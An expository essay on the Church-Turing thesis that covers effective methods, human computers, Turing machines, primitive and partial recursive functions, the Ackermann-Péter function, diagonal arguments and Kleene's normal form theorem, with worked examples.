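# Partial recursive functions, the Church-Turing thesis, and the claim that machines can compute whatever humans can

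## Calculation by rule and what had to be made exact

Whether a machine can compute anything a human can depends on what "compute" means. In 1936, when the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing independently put forward the Church-Turing thesis, the word meant working out an answer on paper by following fixed rules. In that sense, the case for the claim is very strong. People now also use the word for whatever a brain does when someone recognises a face or thinks of a new proof, which the arguments of 1936 did not address. Many writers still cite the thesis as though it made the claim a settled result of mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) warns that some of the claims now going under the thesis's name are "at best very distant relatives" of the original. Extending the claim from the old sense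 to the newer one takes extra premises, and judging them requires knowing exactly what the original thesis covers.

### Functions, questions and texts

The mathematics concerns functions on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …. A function pairs inputs with outputs. For example, squaring pairs 4 with 16, and addition pairs the inputs 3 and 4 with 7. A total function has a value for every input, while a partial function may have no value for some inputs. Subtraction on the natural numbers is partial because 3 − 5 is not a natural number. A function is only the pairing, not a method for working it out, so two different routines for long multiplication compute the same function. A definite function could conceivably have no routine at all.

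Yes-or-no questions fit this form if 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. "Is n prime?" becomes the function with value 1 at 2, 3, 5 and 7 and value 0 at 4, 6 and 8. Church's first example in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936) was the harder question of whether, for a given n, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. He asked for a function that gives the answer for each n and that somebody could calculate. Without the second requirement "the problem becomes trivial", because some function obviously has the right values.

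Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the answer in Church's example is yes for n = 1 and n = 2 and no for every larger n. The function was already calculable in 1936, although nobody could then have shown which simple rule was the right one. A function is calculable if a method for calculating it exists, whether or not anyone has found the method or can prove that it works.

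Texts become numbers by coding. Church adapted a device of the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel: give each symbol a number, then use those numbers as powers of the successive primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. For a small example, let the letter A have the number 1, the arrow → ("if … then") the number 2, and the sign ¬ ("not") the number 3. The formula A → A is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, and its code is

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.

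Anyone given the number 90 can recover the formula by factoring 90 into primes, because a number has only one prime factorization. The formula ¬A gets the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24.

Questions about texts can now be restated as questions about numbers. A tautology is a formula that is true whether its letters stand for truths or falsehoods, as A → A is and ¬A is not. Let T be the function whose value is 1 at the code of a tautology and 0 everywhere else. Then T(90) = 1 and T(24) = 0. T(4) is also 0, because 4 is the code of a lone arrow, which is not a formula. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, observed more generally that any request for a "general process" to settle questions of some kind can be restated as a request for a process to determine whether a given integer n has a certain property. Restricting the theory to numbers therefore loses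 very little, since it still covers every finite text in a finite alphabet, including proofs, contracts and computer programs.

### Effective methods and the people who used them

The word "method" needs more care. Logicians call a method effective when it meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly as follows:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of which takes a finite number of symbols to write down.
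2. Anyone who carries it out without error reaches the result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment but paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The standard example is the truth-table test for tautologies. For the formula A → (B → A), the table has one row for each way of making A and B true or false. Filling in the rows requires only the fact that "if … then" is false when its first part is true and its second part is false, and true otherwise.

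| A | B | B → A | A → (B → A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true |

Every entry in the last column is "true", so the formula is a tautology. The instructions fit on half a page, the procedure ends after four rows, and someone who didn't know what the letters stood for would get the same answer as a professor of logic. "Look for a neat proof" is decent advice, but it fails the fourth condition.

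The third condition includes the words "in principle" because some effective methods would take too long for anyone to carry out in practice. Each new letter doubles the number of rows in the table, so a formula with thirty letters needs more than a billion rows, and no one will ever fill them in by hand. The test is still effective because the person in the definition is an idealisation who never tires, dies or runs out of paper.

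In 1936 this person's job title was "computer". Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes several of the offices where such people worked. At the US Army's ballistics laboratory, one shell trajectory took 30 to 40 hours to compute by hand. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in 1938 and staffed with unemployed workers, produced 28 volumes of tables. Its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, broke complex calculations into basic steps that people with only fundamental skills could carry out at the same time. This applied the fourth condition to office work, since the instructions were designed so that the workers would not need ingenuity.

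The word "computer" could still mean a person after the first electronic machines were built. In 1947 Turing promised that the ACE, an electronic machine he had designed, would "do the work of about 10,000 computers", meaning people. According to Communications of the ACM, phrases like "digital computer" came into wide use to distinguish the machines from human computers. So when Turing wrote in 1936 of "the computer" and his "state of mind", he was describing a clerk. In that paper, a "computable" number is one that a human computer could write out digit by digit, given enough time.

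The word "mechanical" is similarly misleading. In the technical literature, a mechanical procedure is an effective one, which a person can follow by rule without thinking about what it means. The word implies nothing about gears or circuits. Logicians can therefore sensibly ask whether a machine could carry out a procedure that is not mechanical, even though the question sounds trivial. They are asking whether some device could produce answers that no rule-following clerk could reach.

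### A problem that needed a definition

Mathematicians managed for centuries with an informal idea of method. They had to make it exact because of the decision problem, often known by its German name, *Entscheidungsproblem*. The problem concerns first-order logic, which adds "every", "some", and letters for properties and relations to "and", "not" and "if … then". For example, first-order logic can express the statement that if one person admires everybody, then everybody has an admirer. This statement is valid because it holds whatever people there are and whoever admires whom. The reverse, that if everybody has an admirer then one person admires everybody, is not valid. The decision problem is to find a single effective method that determines, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid.

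David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. They asked whether a formula is valid. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked whether a formula is provable from the axioms and rules of the logic. The two questions have the same answer because Gödel had shown that every valid first-order formula has a proof.

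If a branch of mathematics rests on a finite list of first-order axioms, a decision method for first-order logic would settle every question about what follows from them. The axioms can be joined into one formula P, and a statement S follows from them exactly when "if P then S" is provable. *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann spoke of such a method as a philosophers' stone and imagined handing the proving of theorems over to "mathematical laborers". The method would also have shown whether a system of axioms contradicts itself, a pressing worry after the paradoxes of set theory.

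Half of such a method was easy to find. A proof is a finite text, so a clerk can go through all possible proofs in order and will eventually reach a proof of the formula, if it has one. If it has none, the search goes on forever, and the clerk never learns that it will fail. Truth tables do not help, because a first-order formula can be about infinitely many things and no finite table lists all the cases. By the early 1930s logicians had full decision methods for various fragments of first-order logic. Leopold Löwenheim had dealt with formulas that mention properties but no relations, and Frank Ramsey with formulas whose only quantifiers are "every", all at the front. Hilbert thought a method for the rest would eventually be found.

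Others doubted it. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said in 1928 that such a system of rules was not to be expected. John von Neumann had written a year earlier that there seemed to be no general method, but conceded that he had no idea how anyone would prove this. The difficulty was that such a proof has to cover all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of, and so requires an exact definition of "method". To show that a method exists, it is enough to produce one, which people can recognise without being able to define the word.

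Turing later compared "systematic method" with "vegetable", a word people understand well enough in ordinary use but find hard to apply to rhubarb, coal or a lettuce they have just eaten. He wrote that this ordinary understanding is no use for an impossibility proof, because one must be able to say of any proposed method "whether it is allowable or not". The list of four conditions has the same weakness, since it leaves "insight" and "ingenuity" unexplained.

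Church and Turing each supplied an exact substitute in 1936, and each used it to show that the decision problem has no solution. Church, who published a few months earlier, offered his definition as a replacement for a "somewhat vague intuitive notion". He used recursive functions, which mathematicians build up from simple arithmetic. Turing described a machine. Strictly speaking, their proofs show that no recursive function and no Turing machine solves the problem. The conclusion that no effective method solves it also depends on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that the exact notion leaves no effective method out.

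### Turing's machine

Turing got his definition by stripping down the clerk. "We may compare a man in the process of computing" a number, he wrote, to a machine with a finite number of conditions. The machine has these parts:

- a tape, which stands in for the paper and consists of a row of squares, each either blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet;
- a head, which is on one square at a time and can read it, write on it and move to the next square on the left or right;
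- a finite number of states, of which the machine is in exactly one at any moment, and which correspond to the clerk's states of mind;
- a finite table of instructions, which fixes, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

The number of states is finite because, in Turing's words, "the human memory is necessarily limited". Tape and time, however, are unlimited so that the definition does not exclude a function merely because either ran out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains.

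Addition makes a good first example. Write a number as that many strokes, so that 2 is 11 and 3 is 111, and leave one blank square, shown as □, between the two numbers. The head starts on the first stroke of the first number or, if that number is 0, on the separating blank. Four lines are enough:

| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1 | □ | right | q₂ |
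| q₁ | □ | □ | right | halt |
| q₂ | 1 | 1 | right | q₂ |
| q₂ | □ | 1 | right | halt |

The idea is to rub out the first stroke and use it to fill the gap. For 2 + 3 the run goes as follows, with brackets around the square under the head:

| Step | Tape | State |
|---|---|---|
| start | [1] 1 □ 1 1 1 | q₁ |
| 1 | □ [1] □ 1 1 1 | q₂ |
| 2 | □ 1 [□] 1 1 1 | q₂ |
| 3 | □ 1 1 [1] 1 1 | halt |

Five strokes remain in an unbroken row. The same four lines add any two numbers, however large. Following them, by machine or with a pencil, requires no knowledge that the strokes stand for numbers or that the task is addition. Turing argued in the same paper that machines of this kind can do everything a human computer can.

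Turing's own first example also has four lines. It prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square and starts again, producing the sequence 010101…, which is one third in binary. Turing meant it to run forever because he was interested in the endless digits of real numbers, and he considered a machine defective if it printed only finitely many digits. The convention that a machine halts when it has its answer came from the American logician Emil Post. A table of instructions is itself a finite text, so it has a code too. By replacing letters with digits, Turing turned this one into a 47-digit number that begins 31332531.

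Under the halting convention, a machine that never stops gives no answer. We can make the addition machine fail to halt on some inputs by changing the last line of its table so that in state q₂, on reading a blank, it leaves the square blank, moves right and stays in q₂. With inputs 2 and 3, the head now passes over the remaining strokes and continues along the empty tape forever. With inputs 0 and 3, the machine still halts after one step with three strokes on the tape. The altered table is as exact as the original, and it computes a partial function, which equals the second number when the first is 0 and is undefined otherwise.

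## Recursive functions, from simple recursion to unbounded search

Turing based his definition on the single steps a clerk can take when calculating. The other exact definition of 1936 starts from arithmetic, with a few functions that anyone can calculate and a few rules for making new functions from old ones. The rules are chosen so that anyone who can calculate the old functions can also calculate the new one, which makes every function built this way calculable. The converse, that every calculable function can be built this way, is harder to establish, and it is false for the first class of functions that logicians defined by this method.

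### Building functions by recursion

A recursive definition gives a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting its value at y + 1 from its value at y. The factorial is the usual example:

```
0! = 1
(y + 1)! = (y + 1) × y!
```

So 4! = 4 × 3! = 4 × 3 × 2! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 0! = 24. The rule isn't circular, even though the factorial appears on both sides, because each use moves to a smaller number and the calculation stops at 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), Hermann Grassmann defined addition and multiplication this way in 1861, and Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that such a definition always determines exactly one function. Gödel described the whole class precisely in 1931, in the paper that proved his incompleteness theorems. He called its members "recursive", and the Hungarian mathematician Rózsa Péter later introduced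 the present name, "primitive recursive".

A function is primitive recursive if finitely many uses of these five clauses produce it:

1. The constant 0 is primitive recursive.
2. So is the successor function, S(x) = x + 1.
3. So is every projection, which takes a fixed number of inputs and returns one of them. For example, the projection that returns the second of three inputs has the value 4 at (7, 4, 9).
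4. Composition: if g, h₁, …, hₘ are primitive recursive, so is the function f(x) = g(h₁(x), …, hₘ(x)).
5. Primitive recursion: if g and h are primitive recursive, so is the function f that satisfies f(x, 0) = g(x) and f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y)).

In the last two clauses x may stand for several inputs, and in the last it may also stand for none. Addition comes from the successor function by primitive recursion:

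```
add(x, 0) = x
add(x, y + 1) = S(add(x, y))
```

Here g is the projection that returns its only input. The function h receives x, y and the previous value, and returns the successor of the previous value. The projections look pointless until one tries to write this h officially, because they are what allows it to ignore x and y. To compute 2 + 3, the clerk unwinds the definition until the second input is 0 and then counts up:

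```
add(2, 3) = S(add(2, 2))
          = S(S(add(2, 1)))
          = S(S(S(add(2, 0))))
          = S(S(S(2)))
          = 5
```

Multiplication repeats addition in the way that addition repeats the successor function:

```
mult(x, 0) = 0
mult(x, y + 1) = add(x, mult(x, y))
```

So 2 × 3 = 2 + (2 + (2 + 0)) = 6. Repeating multiplication gives powers.

Going downwards takes a small trick, since the only arithmetic in the clauses is adding 1. The predecessor function has pred(0) = 0 and pred(y + 1) = y. Repeating it gives a subtraction that stops at 0, usually written with a dotted minus sign, so that 5 ∸ 3 = 2 and 3 ∸ 5 = 0. Yes-or-no questions then become sums. For instance, 1 ∸ (x ∸ y) is 1 when x is at most y and 0 otherwise. Moschovakis (2014), in *Recursion and Computation*, continues in this way through remainders and divisibility to a test for primes and a function that gives the nth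 prime. That function relies on a limited search. After any prime p there is another no later than p! + 1, so a clerk looking for the next prime after 5 knows before starting that it will turn up by 121. (It turns up at 7.)

The prime-number coding of texts is primitive recursive too. Gödel used this in 1931 to show that the relation "x codes a proof of the formula coded by y" is primitive recursive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that the primitive recursive functions include virtually every number-theoretic function that mathematicians meet outside logic and the theory of computation.

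All these functions are total. Zero, successor and projections have a value for every input, and composing total functions gives a total function. A primitive recursion with second input y applies h exactly y times and then stops, like a program loop whose number of rounds is fixed before it begins. Unlike the altered addition machine, none of these computations can run forever.

### Changing the diagonal

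A short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays, shows that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive, though in 1931 it would have been natural to conclude that they all were.

Every primitive recursive function has a finite definition, which can be coded as a number. A clerk can go through the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and keep those that code a correctly formed definition of a function with one input. This gives a list g₀, g₁, g₂, … that contains every primitive recursive function with one input. Most appear many times, because a function has many definitions. Suppose the list began with the four functions below.

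| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₀(x) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g₁(x) = x + 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| g₂(x) = 2x | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| g₃(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | **9** |

Adding 1 to each number on the diagonal gives the values 1, 3, 5, 10, … of a new function, δ(x) = gₓ(x) + 1. This function differs from g₀ at 0, from g₁ at 1, and so on down the list. If δ were on the list, say as gⱼ, then gⱼ(j) would equal gⱼ(j) + 1, which is impossible. So δ is not primitive recursive.

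A clerk can still calculate δ. To find δ(x), the clerk works out the definition of gₓ, calculates gₓ(x) and adds 1. The calculation always ends, so this is an effective method, and δ is a total calculable function outside the class.

The argument uses only two facts about the primitive recursive functions, that a clerk can generate a list of them and that every function on the list is total. Adding δ to the basic functions therefore does not help, because a clerk can list the enlarged class too and change its diagonal in the same way. The argument seems to defeat any exact definition of "calculable", since listing the functions that satisfy the definition would let a clerk construct a calculable function outside the list.

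### The Ackermann-Péter function

One might suspect that δ escapes only because somebody contrived it to escape. There is a more natural example, which turns on how fast functions can grow. Multiplication repeats addition, powers repeat multiplication, and one can carry on: repeated powers give towers of exponents, repeating towers gives something larger still. Each operation in this sequence is primitive recursive. Hilbert suggested in 1926 that the function covering all of them at once, with the position in the sequence as one of its inputs, is not. Ackermann published a proof in 1928, for a version with three inputs. Péter later found a simpler one with two, which Moschovakis defines by three equations. With k for the first input, they are:

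```
A(0, x) = x + 1
A(k + 1, 0) = A(k, 1)
A(k + 1, x + 1) = A(k, A(k + 1, x))
```

The values make more sense as a table.

| k | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Rule for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | x + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | x + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2x + 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 | 2^(x + 3) − 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65536 − 3 | 2^(2^65536) − 3 | a tower of x + 3 twos, minus 3 |

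Each entry can be found in the row above, at the position given by the number immediately to its left. Since A(2, 2) = 7, A(2, 3) = A(1, 7) = 9, and since A(3, 2) = 29, A(3, 3) = A(2, 29) = 61. Similarly, A(4, 2) = A(3, 65,533) = 2^65536 − 3, which has 19,729 digits even though the only arithmetic in the three equations is adding 1.

The calculation always ends, however long it takes. Row 0 has a value in every position. If a row has a value in every position, so does the row below it, because each entry in the lower row equals an entry in the upper row, at a position determined by the equations. So A is total, and a clerk with unlimited time and paper can calculate it.

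Each row of the table is primitive recursive, but the whole function A is not. Moschovakis outlines the proof in a series of exercises. The main step is to show that every primitive recursive function f stays below some row m, meaning that f(x) < A(m, x) for every x. Zero, successor and projections stay below a low row, and each use of composition or primitive recursion raises the bound by only finitely many rows. If A were primitive recursive, then A(x, x) would be too, so some fixed m would satisfy A(x, x) < A(m, x) for every x. Setting x = m gives A(m, m) < A(m, m), a contradiction.

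The identification of calculable functions with primitive recursive functions therefore fails, and the way it fails matters for any later proposal. The evidence from examples had looked excellent, since every primitive recursive function is calculable and practically every calculable function mathematicians had come across was primitive recursive. But their examples came from ordinary arithmetic, where the exceptions do not come up. In the 1930s Péter studied recursions on two variables at once, then three, and so on, which give larger and larger classes. Each class consists of total functions that a clerk can list, so the diagonal argument produces a calculable function outside it.

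### Search without a limit

Primitive recursion requires a limit on a calculation's length before the calculation starts. Moschovakis illustrates this with twin primes, primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 5 and 11. To find the first twin prime from 6 onwards, test 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 and stop at 11. The same procedure works from any starting point as long as another twin prime exists. But when Moschovakis wrote, nobody had proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, and nobody knew a formula like p! + 1 for the maximum length of the search. Moschovakis calls the procedure "dumb search" and suggests that it may be the most basic one for making algorithms.

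The μ-operator turns this search into a way of making functions. Given a function f, which may itself be partial, it makes a new function of x:

μy(f(x, y) = 0) is the number z such that f(x, z) = 0 and, for every w smaller than z, f(x, w) has a value and that value is not 0. If there is no such z, then μy(f(x, y) = 0) has no value.

One example is the search for the least y with y² = x. The distance between x and y² is a primitive recursive function that equals 0 exactly when y² = x, so it can serve as f. For x = 9, its values at y = 0, 1, 2, 3 are 9, 8, 5, 0, so the search stops and returns 3. For x = 10, the values are 10, 9, 6, 1, 6, 15, 26 and so on. They never reach 0, so the search never stops, and the function it defines has no value at 10.

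A person would give up at y = 4 because 16 is already too big, but the operator doesn't use this fact about squares. A different definition could search only up to x and return x + 1 if the search fails. This gives a primitive recursive function with the value 3 at 9 and 11 at 10. So the value at 10 is missing because of how the search was set up, and it is still easy to determine which numbers are perfect squares.

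The requirement that every earlier f(x, w) have a value can change the result of a search. Suppose f(0) has no value because its calculation never ends, while f(1) = 0. Under the exact definition, the search for the least y with f(y) = 0 has no value, although on an ordinary reading the answer would be 1. The definition matches what a clerk could calculate, since a clerk who starts with f(0) never reaches f(1).

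The clerk could instead alternate between the two calculations, doing a few steps of f(0), then a few of f(1). The clerk would then learn that f(1) = 0, but not that 1 is the least such number, because the calculation of f(0) might still end with the answer 0. The American logician Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's at Princeton, drew this distinction in a footnote to *On notation for ordinal numbers* (1938). There is a partial recursive function that finds some suitable y, if one exists, even when earlier cases have no value, but it need not find the least.

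Dropping the requirement would also let in functions that nobody can calculate. Let f(x, 1) be 0 for every x, and let f(x, 0) be 0 if the xth program stops on input x and have no value otherwise. This f is calculable as a partial function. Without the requirement, the least y with f(x, y) = 0 is 0 if the xth program stops on input x and 1 if it doesn't. A program that calculated this y for every x would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

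The partial recursive functions are those that can be built from zero, successor and projections by composition, primitive recursion and the μ-operator. A partial recursive function that is total is called recursive. "Partial" here means "possibly partial", so every recursive function is also partial recursive. Composition and primitive recursion work as before, except that a result has a value only if everything that goes into it does. If r(x) is the square-root function above, then 0 × r(10) has no value, even though 0 times any number is 0, because the clerk never finishes computing r(10) and so never gets to the multiplication.

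### Defining a function by equations

Logicians first got beyond primitive recursion to a fully general definition by generalising the equations, not by using the μ-operator. Gödel did this in lectures at Princeton in the spring of 1934. The equations for addition and for the Ackermann-Péter function have different shapes, but a clerk uses both in the same way, by putting in numbers and replacing equals by equals. Gödel allowed any finite set of equations that works like this.

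The French mathematician Jacques Herbrand had suggested something similar in a letter of 1931: a function is recursive if a set of equations has it as its one and only solution. Gödel changed the condition, as Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, explains, to make sure that the values could be calculated. Gödel's version asks what a clerk can derive from the equations using two rules:

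- put numerals for the variables in an equation;
- after deriving an equation such as f(2) = 4, replace f(2) by 4 on the right-hand side of another equation.

A function is general recursive if some finite set of equations lets the clerk derive exactly one value for each input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a small example, in which g is a helper:

```
f(0) = 0
g(x) = f(x) + 1
f(x + 1) = g(x) + 1
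```

From f(0) = 0 the clerk gets g(0) = 1, then f(1) = 2, then g(1) = 3, then f(2) = 4. These equations define f as the doubling function. The three equations for the Ackermann-Péter function also qualify as a definition of this kind, without any change.

The equation f(x) = f(x) + f(x) shows why Gödel's change matters. Its only solution among functions on the natural numbers is the function that is always 0, so the equation would satisfy Herbrand's condition as Gödel reported it. But a clerk who wants f(5) gets only f(5) = f(5) + f(5), and can't replace anything on the right without already having the value of f(5). The two rules therefore never produce that value, although a mathematician can find it by reasoning about the equation.

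Other sets of equations fail more plainly. The pair f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1 gives two values for every input, and f(x) = f(x) gives none. In a 1965 letter, which Kleene quotes, Gödel recalled that in 1934 he had been "not at all convinced" that the definition covered all possible recursions.

In 1936 Kleene connected these equations with unbounded search. His paper on general recursive functions proved that every one of them comes from primitive recursive functions with a single use of the μ-operator, a result now called the normal form theorem. In the other direction, equations can carry out a search. Kleene, in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943), gave a set that does so. If p is the function to be tested for 0, the result r and a helper s satisfy these equations:

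```
s(0, x, y) = y
s(z + 1, x, y) = s(p(x, y + 1), x, y + 1)
r(x) = s(p(x, 0), x, 0)
```

The first input of s holds the latest value of p, and the last holds the number under test. With p as the distance between x and y², the calculation for 9 goes

r(9) = s(9, 9, 0) = s(8, 9, 1) = s(5, 9, 2) = s(0, 9, 3) = 3.

For 10, the computation goes through s(10, 10, 0), s(9, 10, 1), s(6, 10, 2), s(1, 10, 3), s(6, 10, 4) and so on without end. The equations give no value at 10, so they do not define a general recursive function, though they are still valid instructions.

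Kleene's 1938 paper on ordinal notations accepted such cases. By Kleene's account, it was the first explicit use of partial functions in the theory, and Church and Turing had both deliberately avoided them in 1936. Under the 1943 paper's definition, a partial recursive function has at most one derivable value for each input, whereas a general recursive function must have exactly one. The partial recursive functions are exactly those that the μ-operator gives, and the total ones are exactly the general recursive functions.

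### Why the diagonal argument stops working

Allowing functions to be undefined for some arguments removes the diagonal objection that applied to every earlier class. Each partial recursive function has a finite definition, whose code is an index of the function. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … be the one-place partial recursive functions in order of index, with the function that is undefined everywhere filling in wherever a number codes no definition. As before, define a function by changing the diagonal: d(x) = φₓ(x) + 1.

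A clerk can follow this instruction for any x, although the calculation may not end. The function d is itself partial recursive, because a single partial recursive function can take any index and input and compute the function with that index on that input. So d is on the list, at some index j. Then d(j) is φⱼ(j), because d and φⱼ are the same function, and it is also φⱼ(j) + 1, by the definition of d. This would be a contradiction if d were total, but since d is partial, it proves only that d has no value at j.

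To find d(j), the clerk looks up definition number j, which is the definition of d. To apply it, the clerk must calculate φⱼ(j) and add 1. But calculating φⱼ(j) means finding d(j), so the clerk starts again and never gets to add the 1.

Filling in the missing values of d, for example with zeros, gives a total function, but that function cannot be recursive. If it were, it would have some index k. Since φₖ would be total, φₖ(k) would have a value, and d(k) would be φₖ(k) + 1. But φₖ agrees with d wherever d has a value, so φₖ(k) would equal φₖ(k) + 1, a contradiction. Kleene had noted in *On notation for ordinal numbers* that some partial recursive functions cannot be extended to recursive functions, and in 1943 he gave this as one of the reasons for introducing partial functions.

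A more promising attack is to go through the list, throw out every function that lacks a value somewhere, and change the diagonal of what remains. The new function would be total, and it would differ from every recursive function. If an algorithm could do the throwing out, the new function would also be calculable, and the definition would be too narrow. But suppose the algorithm itself is recursive. Then the new function is recursive as well, so it is on the reduced list, and it has to differ from itself. Hence no recursive procedure picks out exactly the indices of total functions. (That no algorithm of any kind does so follows if the Church-Turing thesis is true.)

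It follows that no recursive test can tell in general whether a set of equations meets the requirement in Gödel's 1934 definition, which is to give exactly one value for each input. Particular cases may still have proofs, like the one above for the Ackermann-Péter function. In other cases, a proof would require solving a hard problem. For example, "find the first twin prime from x onwards" defines a total function if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes.

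Kleene came up against this obstacle before any of these definitions was in print. From 1932 he had been testing Church's λ-calculus, a notation for functions with rules for substituting one expression into another, to see which functions on the positive integers it could express. At first he could not express even the predecessor function. He found a way while in a dentist's office, and when he showed it to Church, Church said he had just about convinced himself that there was none. Kleene arrived at the μ-operator in the same work, while looking for still harder examples. He called the expression that carried out the search P, for "perpetual motion function", because the search might never end.

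When Church proposed that the functions expressible in the λ-calculus are all the effectively calculable ones, Kleene "sat down to disprove it" with a diagonal argument. He quickly realised that the diagonal step could not be carried out effectively, and became "overnight a supporter of the thesis". He does not say exactly what failed, but it was presumably selecting the expressions that define total functions.

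Kleene had good reason to be impressed, since the argument he tried works against any class of total functions that a clerk can list. But the argument can also fail against a class that is too narrow. If a class contains only the function with no values, changing its diagonal gives the same empty function back, so the argument cannot lead outside the class, even though the class leaves out addition. Kleene had found that the most obvious way to refute Church's proposal does not work. He already knew from two years of trying that Church's class contained every calculable function he could think of, including some that Church had expected to fall outside it.

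## One universal function, and the functions no program computes

The argument that the diagonal function d is partial recursive assumed, without proof, that a single partial recursive function can take any index and any input and carry out the definition with that index. Kleene's 1936 proof of this claim relies on the difference between finding a calculation and checking one. Nobody can say in advance how long a calculation will take, but once it has ended there is a finite record of it, which is routine to check.

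### Numbers for definitions and numbers for calculations

Every definition first needs an index. Tourlakis (2006), in *Kleene Normal Form*, codes a sequence of numbers by prime powers, much as Gödel did, but adds 1 to each exponent so that a 0 at the end of a sequence still leaves a trace. The successor function gets the sequence 0, 1, 1 (a basic function, with one input, namely successor), so its index is 2¹ × 3² × 5² = 450. The index of a more complicated function codes the operation that forms it, the number of inputs and the indices of its parts. Composition is operation 1, so S(S(x)), the function that adds 2, gets the sequence 1, 1, 450, 450. Its index is

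2² × 3² × 5⁴⁵¹ × 7⁴⁵¹,

which has 698 digits.

A record of a calculation is made of entries such as "the function with index 450 has the value 4 at 3". Entries about basic functions can stand alone. Any other entry needs further entries to support it:

| Entry | Supporting entries |
|---|---|
| S(S(x)) has the value 5 at 3 | S has the value 4 at 3, and S has the value 5 at 4 |
| the square-root search has the value 3 at 9 | the distance from 9 to y² is 9 at y = 0, 8 at y = 1, 5 at y = 2 and 0 at y = 3 |

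The entries about distances need other entries to support them, and so on down to the basic functions. The whole record is finite, so it has a code s. A search that never ends has no record, because its entry would need infinitely many others to support it.

To check a record, a clerk goes through the entries and confirms that each has the right support. Every index, input and value that the clerk has to look at is part of the record, and is therefore a smaller number than s. This gives the check a limit known in advance, which is what primitive recursion requires. Let T(e, x, s) be the relation that holds when s codes a correct and complete record of the function with index e on input x, and let U(s) be the value in the record's main entry. Both T and U are primitive recursive, and for every e and x

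φₑ(x) ≃ U(μs T(e, x, s)).

This is Kleene's normal form theorem. The expression μs T(e, x, s) stands for the least s for which T(e, x, s) holds, and ≃ means that the two sides have the same value or that neither has one. The Open Logic Project's *The Normal Form Theorem* describes the right-hand side as a procedure that searches through all possible records, tests whether each one is a record of the required calculation, and extracts the value from the first that passes. T and U are the same for every function with one input, and only e changes.

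One unbounded search is therefore always enough. A definition may use the μ-operator many times, with some searches nested inside others, but the record of the whole calculation contains the records of all the inner ones, so a single search for that record can replace them all. In programming terms, any program can be rewritten so that it has only one loop whose number of rounds isn't fixed before the loop starts.

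Moschovakis warns that the normal form rarely, if ever, gives an efficient algorithm. To add 2 to 3 with the index above, a clerk would have to test 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a number larger than 2ᵉ, where e has 698 digits.

### Why Turing machines compute the same functions

The same coding works for Turing machines. Mayr (2023), in *Normal Form Theorem for recursive functions*, codes a machine's whole situation (its state, its tape and the position of its head) as one number. The addition machine from earlier shows how. Number the squares 0, 1, 2, … and assign them the primes 2, 3, 5, …. The tape's number is the product of the primes whose squares hold a stroke. For 2 + 3 the run is:

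| Step | Tape | Tape's number | Head on square | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 1 □ 1 1 1 | 2 × 3 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 6,006 | 0 | q₁ |
| 1 | □ 1 □ 1 1 1 | 3 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 3,003 | 1 | q₂ |
| 2 | □ 1 □ 1 1 1 | 3 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 3,003 | 2 | q₂ |
| 3 | □ 1 1 1 1 1 | 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 15,015 | 3 | halt |

Erasing a stroke divides the tape's number by a prime, and writing one multiplies it by a prime. A primitive recursive function can therefore calculate each situation from the one before, and a primitive recursion on n gives the situation after n steps. The only unbounded search is for the first n at which the machine has halted. The answer, 5 in this example, is the number of prime factors in the last tape number. If the machine never halts, the search never ends and the function has no value. So every function that a Turing machine computes is partial recursive.

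This argument depends little on tapes. Moschovakis proves the same result for any machine whose states we can number so that recursive functions handle the input, the step from one state to the next, the test for stopping, and the output.

For the converse, we build a Turing machine for each clause in the definition of the partial recursive functions. Zero, successor and projections are easy. For composition, the machine computes the inner functions, keeps their results on separate stretches of tape and then computes the outer function from them. Turing had already written general-purpose tables for copying, comparing and erasing symbols. For primitive recursion, the machine keeps a tally of the rounds left and erases one stroke per round. For the μ-operator, it starts with y = 0 and computes f(x, y). If the result is 0, it halts with y as its answer; otherwise it adds a stroke to y and repeats.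 If the calculation of some f(x, y) never ends, the machine never reaches the next y, which agrees with the exact definition of the operator.

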